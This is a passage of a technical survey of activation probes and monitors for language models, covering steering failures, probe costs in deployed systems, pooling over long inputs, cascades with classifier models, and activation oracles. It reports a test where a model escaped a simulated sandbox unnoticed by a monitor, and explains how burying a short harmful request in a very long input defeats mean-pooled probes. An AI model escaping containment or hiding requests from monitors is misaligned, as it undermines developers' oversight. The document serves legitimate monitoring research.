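As Cao suggested after the failed three-corridor intervention, a probe can rely on activations that merely accompany the ones a network uses. Tiwari and colleagues also measured how their edits to Gemma-2-9B changed the truth probe's reading. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the reading by 24% but flipped few of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped at least twice as many answers, although it changed the reading by only 5%.

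Even those effective edits didn't make the model more truthful. In one test, they flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", without improving accuracy.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and imitations of public figures, and found that how well a direction separated two classes didn't predict how well steering with it worked. But some directions that probes can read do control behaviour. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for language reliably changed the language a model wrote in, across several model families and sizes. Removing the direction didn't erase all of the model's information about language, so the model probably also represents language elsewhere.

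### Later layers that push back

Later layers can also cancel part of an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70%. At that rate, if the disabled layer had raised the right answer's score by 2, the other layer would restore 1.4, leaving a loss of 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation after disabling single attention heads in several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

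This behaviour looks like a response to damage, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, in which some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes without it, and $\gamma_r$ is fixed. Suppose the signal adds 1 to an answer's score and one later component has $\gamma = -0.4$, so the net effect is 0.6. If researchers remove the signal, the component's contribution of $-0.4$ disappears too, and the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The component seems to have repaired 40% of the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads the researchers could test followed this rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

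If the same rule applies to steering, a push of 5 would have a net effect of 3, so later layers would weaken the edit without cancelling it. Partial compensation is therefore a poor explanation for results of exactly zero. Basu and colleagues set 20 hazard-related features in layer 14 to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases, and none of the model's classifications changed. They suggest that later layers compensated, but they didn't measure what those layers did. Editing random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too small.

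### What a failed edit shows

A failed edit shows only that this change, at this place and strength, didn't alter the behaviour the researchers measured. The model may still use the information. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two kinds of circuit. In one, either of two components can produce the answer, so breaking one has no effect even though both are working. In the other, the answer needs both components, so repairing only one in a broken run has no effect. Researchers therefore learn more by both breaking working runs and repairing broken ones, and by patching several places at once.

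Steering towards the correct answer also helps to find the cause of a failure. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, this corrected only 18% of errors, so even a perfect probe could have corrected few errors with the same kind of edit at that layer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it corrected 94%, while steering towards the probe's answer corrected 31%, so the main problem there was the probe's accuracy. In a second version of their experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues made the edit at a fixed place. On four small models from outside the Pythia family, even steering towards the correct answer then corrected at most 38% of errors.

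The failed patches on GPT-OSS-20B are hard to interpret partly because they lack a comparison of this kind. Patching several neighbouring layers together, but not every layer, could show how widely the model spreads the information.

### Whether failure grows with model size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested this most directly. They steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests, and the effect shrank as the models grew. They fitted the curve

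$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the largest effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly all of the decline comes between the first two. A curve with three adjustable constants can also fit almost any three points, so the close fit is no evidence for a general law. Ali and colleagues suggest trying stronger vectors or several layers at once on larger models, and either might restore the effect.

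Larger models may also be better at recovering from steering in their written answers. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. When steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began its answer to a probability question with standing, sitting and lying down, then admitted a mistake and gave a better answer. It openly corrected itself like this in 3.8% of responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers can't say whether size, architecture or training caused the difference. Some of the recovery also comes from the model reading its own off-topic text, because it corrected itself more often when the researchers supplied such text without steering.

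In the repair experiment, the share of errors corrected doesn't decline steadily with model size. Steering towards the probe's answer corrected 67% of errors in Pythia-1.4B and 65% in Pythia-6.9B. In the Qwen2.5 models, the share was 31% at 1.5 billion parameters, 29% at 7 billion and 52% at 14 billion, although the largest model made few errors. Roy and colleagues found no corrections at any size, so their results can't show a trend. None of these studies isolates the effect of model size, which would require a single task, models from one family that differ only in size, and edits that are equally large relative to each model's activations.

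## Probes in deployed language models and what they cost

A company that uses a probe only as an alarm doesn't edit the model's activations, so it can ignore the failures of steering. It needs a probe accurate enough to be useful and cheap enough to run on every conversation. Google and Anthropic have both run such probes on commercial traffic. Running a probe costs almost nothing, but training one and getting access to the activations have larger, separate costs.

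### Running a probe

A language model already computes its activations to write a reply, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a linear probe that takes 46 layers with 4,096 activations each as input. Each activation requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. The main alternative is a second language model that evaluates the conversation. Even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

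Estimates for other systems show a similarly large difference in cost. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probes on Llama 3.3 70B cost about one millionth as much.

Besides adding computation, a probe can delay a reply, which may have to wait for the probe's score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe has about 350,000 weights, and users received each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the model's four graphics processors (GPUs), the system's output fell by 4.8%,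 and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but this raised the number of GPUs from four to five, so output per GPU fell by about 20%.

Running probes in deployed models also takes some ordinary engineering work on the software. Companies serve language models with programs that process many users' tokens together, and Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that the usual tools for reading activations don't run inside these programs. Khatri's open-source library tracks which activations belong to which request and lets a probe stop a reply before the next token. Alfano and colleagues have also connected their probe to two widely used serving programs.

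### Storing activations and training on them

Storage is where language models differ most from small agents. The 6,144 numbers in the Sokoban agent's cell state take up about 12 kilobytes per step at two bytes each. All 106,600 positions in Bush and colleagues' training set would fit in 1.3 gigabytes. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations per token in each of its 24 layers, so one layer of a 100,000-token transcript takes up

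$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}880 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.58 \text{ GB}$$

and all 24 layers take up 13.8 GB. A single long transcript therefore needs about ten times as much space as the small agent's whole training set. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on 2.115 billion tokens, using a layer with 5,120 activations per token. Saving that one layer would take about 21.7 terabytes.

A company doesn't have to save the model's state, because it can keep the text and run it through the model again. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed the exact tokens of each conversation, and their monitors performed almost identically with the replay and with the state from the original run. The text of a 100,000-token transcript takes up less than a megabyte, but the company pays for the extra computation each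 time it replays one.

Developers disagree about whether to save activations for training probes or recompute them. Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2026 probes read every layer, found that moving saved activations into the processors' memory took far longer than recomputing them. Recomputing also let them train several probes at once on each fresh batch. The Google researchers recommend saving activations to disk, because their probes read only one layer and they wanted to test many designs quickly. Both recommendations make sense, since the amount of data grows with the number of layers a probe reads.

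Collecting activations from the largest open models takes specialised engineering. In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, described how it had collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. Goodfire was probably counting each token's whole vector as one activation.

### Finding cyberattack requests in Gemini

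The Google probes classify prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash by whether they ask for help with a cyberattack. This is hard because many legitimate requests look similar. A programmer may ask Gemini to look for weaknesses in their own code, and a student may ask how attackers carried out a data breach. The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and only from the user's side of the conversation.

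The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several messages. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks. Bush and colleagues had about 6.8 million labels for each Sokoban concept, but a usable probe for a language model needs far fewer when experts can easily recognise the concept.

The researchers tested the probes on inputs chosen to differ from the training data. The most difficult were very long, made by surrounding a short request with entire codebases. The ordinary inputs of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

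### How a long input hides a short request

A probe produces a score for every token, but an alarm needs one score for the whole input. Combining the scores is called pooling, and the simplest method is to average them:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of activations at token $j$, $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $n$ is the number of tokens.

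Suppose a probe scores every token of a harmful request 6 and every other token −1, and an alarm goes off when the average score is above 0. If a prompt has 200 tokens and 50 of them belong to the harmful request, the average is (300 − 150) / 200 = 0.75, and the alarm goes off. If the same 50 tokens appear in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is (300 − 899,950) / 900,000, or almost exactly −1, and the alarm doesn't go off. It fails whenever the input contains 300 or more other tokens.

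An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. A small MLP first turns each $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$, and the probe then computes

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The vector $v$ determines each token's score, and $q$ determines the score's weight in the average. The Google probes compute several of these averages, called heads, and add them up. In the example, suppose $q \cdot y_j$ is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then has $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one, so the alarm still works with up to about 44,500 ordinary tokens, but at 900,000 tokens the average falls to −0.94.

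The probe that the researchers selected for further tests calculates this weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

Some run of ten tokens lies entirely inside the harmful request, so the result is 6 however long the input is.

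Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer input has more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each non-overlapping run of ten ordinary tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm. A 200-token prompt has 20 such runs and a 0.02% chance of a false alarm. An input of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 runs and, if they are independent, a 59% chance.

Both weaknesses appear in the results. The last column averages the error rates on nine kinds of test input. In this average, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

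| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Highest single token for each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
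| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

Training the attention probe on long inputs almost eliminated its misses, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to load them in pieces. The rolling-window probe uses a better formula and did nearly as well after training only on short inputs, which avoided most of the added expense.

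In the Google paper's full results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe. The paper makes stronger claims for its probes in places, including that one rolling-window variant, which has a weighted error of 2.50%, outperforms all the language models. The ranking depends on the weights. An earlier version of the measure counted missed attacks a fifth as much, and by that measure the best probe had an error of 0.87%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The uncertainty is also large enough that small differences mean little.

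Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already met the same problem at Anthropic in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their probes looked for requests about biological weapons, and the one that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest language model they tested. Their solution was a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

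$$\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

The input's score is the highest value this average reaches. If ordinary tokens score 0.1 and harmful ones 0.9, three harmful tokens in a row raise the average from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.8, no matter how much text came before them. When the Google researchers applied the same method to a linear probe, the probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.55% of the long ordinary inputs.

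None of these methods requires keeping old activations while the model runs. The moving average needs one stored number. An attention probe needs two for each head, the current average and the total weight so far, and updates both when a new token arrives. So the probe's computation per token stays the same even in a very long conversation.

The researchers gave Google's AI system AlphaEvolve a simple attention probe to improve, and it wrote and tested about 2,500 alternatives. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the researchers' own designs.

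### Labels that cover too much text

A monitor has to classify a model's reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels often apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%, because half of the examples containing it are labelled "harmful".

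In the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each token its own weight in the training penalty:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the probe's logit averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions have logits of −4, −4 and 3, and $\tau$ is 1, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but penalises it heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

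Alfano and colleagues instead changed the training labels by having a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and label each chunk as harmful or harmless under a written policy. In matched tests, probes trained on these labels were much better at finding the harmful requests than probes trained with one label per conversation, scoring 0.900 against 0.641 on a version of AUROC that counts only false alarm rates up to 10%. The probes trained on whole conversations were slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947).

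The final probe is a small recurrent network that updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, and its accuracy was still improving at that amount of data. When they set every monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text.

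This comparison overstates the probe's advantage. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3, and it was trained on a million examples of the policy, while Kimi K3 received the policy only as a prompt. The two performed similarly at detecting whole conversations that contained harm (94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3). For single requests outside a long conversation, Kimi K3 and the two other language models did slightly better than the probe at low false alarm rates. The probe's clearest advantage is that it can find the harmful part of a long conversation with little computation.

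The same setting produced false alarms in only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had more than a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues cite similar monitors from OpenAI and from Goodfire, whose monitors run on Kimi K3.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be used on its own. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical treatment, in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. On six other datasets, mostly of text from real people, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

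Suppose one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. In a million conversations, this probe would correctly flag 430 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. With so many false alarms, a company couldn't refuse every flagged request, but it could have a language model check the 10,420 flagged conversations, about 1% of the total.

A system that works in two stages like this is called a cascade. If the probe costs $c_p$ per conversation, the language model costs $c_m$, and the probe passes on a fraction $f$, the average cost is

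$$C = c_p + f\,c_m$$

With a probe that costs one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model and passes 8% of conversations on to it, the cascade costs about 8% as much as running the language model on every conversation. The language model accounts for almost all of that cost, so a cheaper probe would save almost nothing.

The Google researchers use two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one count as harmless, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini classifies the rest. The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

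A cascade of a probe and a language model can outperform either one alone because they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question with the word "emergency" removed. A language model is less likely to misjudge a conversation because of one word. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, sending it 40% of conversations worked as well as running it on all of them.

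Retraining the probes for a new kind of text also took little labelled data in their tests. Adding 32 examples improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model.

Anthropic's system shows what this can save on a commercial model. Its first classifiers against dangerous requests, which were separate language models, increased computing costs by 23.7%. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, a linear probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the logits of both:

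$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a confident classifier can outweigh a less confident probe.

During a month of real traffic starting in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a single language-model classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues call the trial a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it, while Anthropic's summary calls it deployment. The flag rate is therefore a fair measure of how often the system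 would interrupt users, but the trial may not show how users react to interruptions.

None of these monitors can stop every determined attempt to evade it.

### Who can read the activations

Customers of a closed model receive only its text, so they can't use these probes on it, however little compute the probes need. *AgentDecept* instead probes an open model as it reads that text. This may work well for harmful requests, which any capable model can recognise.

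For much research, an open model is a good substitute for a closed one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. A researcher who only wants to know whether probes work on highly capable models doesn't need access to a closed one.

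A probe takes little compute whatever the size of the model, but a university group may be unable to run the model that supplies its activations. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than one GPU can hold. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good GPU.

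Shared facilities can lower this cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, hosts large open models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. Outsiders need the developer's permission to probe closed models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, each within an agreed scope. An assessor can probe a model only if that scope includes access to the model's activations.

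### Harmful requests and hidden goals

All of these monitors look for something a careful reader could find in the text. Google's probes classify users' requests, and Anthropic's and Reflection AI's also cover the help the model gives. None tests whether a model has a harmful goal of its own, and developers would also lack reliable labels for such goals. McKenzie and colleagues leave detecting scheming to future work, and Alfano and colleagues studied only misuse by users.

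A probe for harmful requests could do well simply because the model understands what it reads. Oldfield and colleagues tested how much more a monitor can learn from the computations that produced a model's behaviour. They asked four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters whether the author of an online anecdote was in the wrong, once with a hint from the user about the answer and once without. They labelled each example by whether the hint changed the model's answer, so they didn't have to judge the model's motives.

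The researchers' monitors were small trained additions to the model that switched on after the conversation and had access to everything the model had computed. One set received the original conversation. Others received altered versions, in which the researchers had paraphrased the user's message, put the whole conversation into a single message, or added a note saying it was a replay. These monitors still had to predict what the model had done in the original.

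Average AUROC on the four models was between 0.96 and 0.98 with the original conversation and between 0.95 and 0.97 with everything in one message. In these tests and similar ones with coding agents, the original never beat the best altered version by more than 0.014. Most of the information the monitors used was therefore available to the same model when it read the same words in a different format. AUROC with paraphrases was only 0.87 to 0.91, so the exact words did matter.

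The model's original activations helped more when paraphrasing the message would have changed the model's behaviour. In those cases, the meaning of the text doesn't determine what the model will do, so a monitor can gain more from the activations. A hidden goal might be a similar case, but a model that follows a user's hint is still responding to something in the prompt.

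## Methods that could extend probing to beliefs and goals

Developers who want to know what a model is trying to do mostly read the reasoning it writes before acting, but models can increasingly work without writing their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models before release for the properties that let a monitor catch bad behaviour. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

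The institute also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

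None of this shows that models have hidden goals, but it gives monitors less written reasoning to check for them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. Methods that read a model's internals might eventually replace the monitoring of written reasoning, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, judges in an issue brief that they aren't good enough yet. Probes could help if researchers had labels for beliefs and goals and knew which concepts to look for. Several lines of research try to provide the labels or identify the concepts.

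### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder might save researchers from having to choose concepts in advance. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a mixture of a few of them. In the original design, it computes a list of feature strengths $z$ and then rebuilds the vector:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to make this penalty small:

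$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero. The features have no names, so researchers usually ask a language model to name each one from the texts that activate it. These names can be wrong. For example, one feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

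If the dictionary contained a clean feature for deception, a researcher could find it from only a few examples, or from examples that included some wrong labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods applied to the model's raw activations, including linear and MLP probes.

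Trying many probes and reporting the best test score will nearly always show an improvement, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Autoencoder probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the researchers flipped some of the labels, the probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with a linear probe.

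They also performed worse under distribution shift. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The comparison depends heavily on how good the ordinary probes are. When both kinds used only the last token, the autoencoder probes outperformed the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use every token, they did better 19.6% of the time on a sample of 60 datasets. That figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token, through an attention-based method. An earlier study that favoured autoencoder probes had used one dataset and a weaker way of combining tokens for the ordinary probe.

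One result looks more promising when labels are unreliable. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On the disputed sentences, a single autoencoder feature matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. But the two were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right.

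These experiments used models with up to 9 billion parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. For now, an ordinary probe is the better choice for a researcher who has labels. A dictionary may still reveal a concept that nobody thought to label, but somebody then has to work out what the feature means. For a feature that might mean "intends to deceive", this raises the labelling problem again.

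### Asking a model about activations

Another approach replaces the classifier with a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider mix of questions, so that one model could in principle replace many separately trained probes.

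Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small trained addition. The researchers run the original model on a text and save its activations. They then give the oracle a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved vector, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved vector $v_i$ to the activations $h_i$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

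$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

If $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. Scaling a saved vector of (0, 20) to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to $h_i$ gives (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, or even the difference between two models' activations.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes/no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the saved activations, which needs no human labels and works on any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, so a university group could do it.

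The hardest tests used secrets that researchers had trained into a model, much like the implanted beliefs used to test lie detectors. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that used only the model's text did better.

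Facts about fictional characters were harder for the oracles to recover. The researchers taught models facts about 100 characters, such as their favourite food and sport, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a character's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. Linear probes had reached only 25% accuracy on a similar dataset, so some of these facts may be hard to read from the activations.

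### Catching invented answers

An uncertain probe gives a score near the middle of its range, but an activation oracle writes a fluent answer even when it has little basis for one, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train it to express uncertainty. Even a correct answer may add nothing to what a reader could learn from the transcript, since the oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that.

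Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on both problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

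However, the answers to these training questions come from the model's written reasoning. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, there will be less material for training oracles on the cases where people most need them.

Asking the same question several times is an easy check. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. The researchers then took ten answers per item and kept the most common one only if at least eight agreed. This kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 items, that is about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones, and 806 items with no answer. An investigator looking for leads might accept this, but an alarm that gives no answer for four in five items would miss a lot.

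Agreement between repeated answers also doesn't reveal errors that the oracle makes every time. Oracles built on Qwen models tended to answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activations contained. On a sycophancy task, one oracle was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, yet its repeated answers would have agreed almost perfectly. The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83. For yes/no questions, researchers should therefore use those probabilities and set the threshold on examples with known answers, as they would for a probe.

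For open questions, the most useful comparison is between the oracle and a model that sees only the text. Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than Qwen3-8B scored when it read the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 when given activations from only the last token. As with a probe, a correct answer doesn't show that the model uses the information.

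When Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on particular tasks, they still didn't beat simple linear probes. Oracles make more sense for questions nobody has turned into a dataset. Two newer designs try to make the answers easier to trust. Predictive concept decoders (Huang and colleagues, 2025) first reduce the activations to a short list of concepts that a person can inspect, then answer from that list. In natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026), one model describes an activation vector in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The reconstruction provides a training signal without human answers, and Bauer and colleagues expect this to work better than predicting nearby words. But a description might allow a good reconstruction and still contain a false sentence, so these descriptions need the same checks.

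### Working out what a task requires

Bush and colleagues chose good concepts for Sokoban because they understood the game. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, offer a more systematic way to choose concepts, based on state abstraction from reinforcement learning. A state abstraction is a rule $\phi$ that treats different states of the world as the same when their differences don't matter for some purpose, so the purpose determines how much detail the rule can discard.

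Suppose an agent stands at the second of five containers in a row. The first holds a car and a key, the second a creature and a letter, the third a beer, the fourth a coat and the fifth a crown. The agent has to take out the key and the letter and move the beer to the fourth container.

| What the abstraction preserves | What the agent must keep track of here |
|---|---|
| The effects and reward of every action | Where every object is and should be, and where the agent is |
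| The long-run value of every action | The agent's position, what it holds, what is within reach, the next object (the letter) and the stops to make: here, one left of here, one right, two right |
| Only the best next action | The letter, which is in this container |

The last two rows have exact definitions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent can still earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^*(s)$ be the best action. The abstraction in the second row may merge two states only if every action has the same value in both:

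$$\phi_Q(s_1) = \phi_Q(s_2) \ \Rightarrow\ Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \text{ for all } a$$

The one in the third row needs only $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$. It can leave out the crown, since the agent should pick up the letter wherever the crown is. A probe for the crown's position could therefore fail on a model that solves the puzzle perfectly.

Li, Cao and Cheung built a text game of this kind and wrote a program to compute the labels for every level. They trained two-layer probes on the activations from which the model predicts its next action. To compare concepts with different numbers of possible answers, they rescaled each probe's F1 score so that random guessing gets 0% and a perfect probe gets 100%. If guessing scores 0.2 and the probe scores 0.6, the rescaled score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 50%.

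Fine-tuning raised the share of puzzles solved from 3% to 88% for Llama 2 13B and from 2% to 92% for Mistral. Models that played well tended to keep the facts that guide action and lose the more general description of the world. Pretrained models that played at random kept neither very well.

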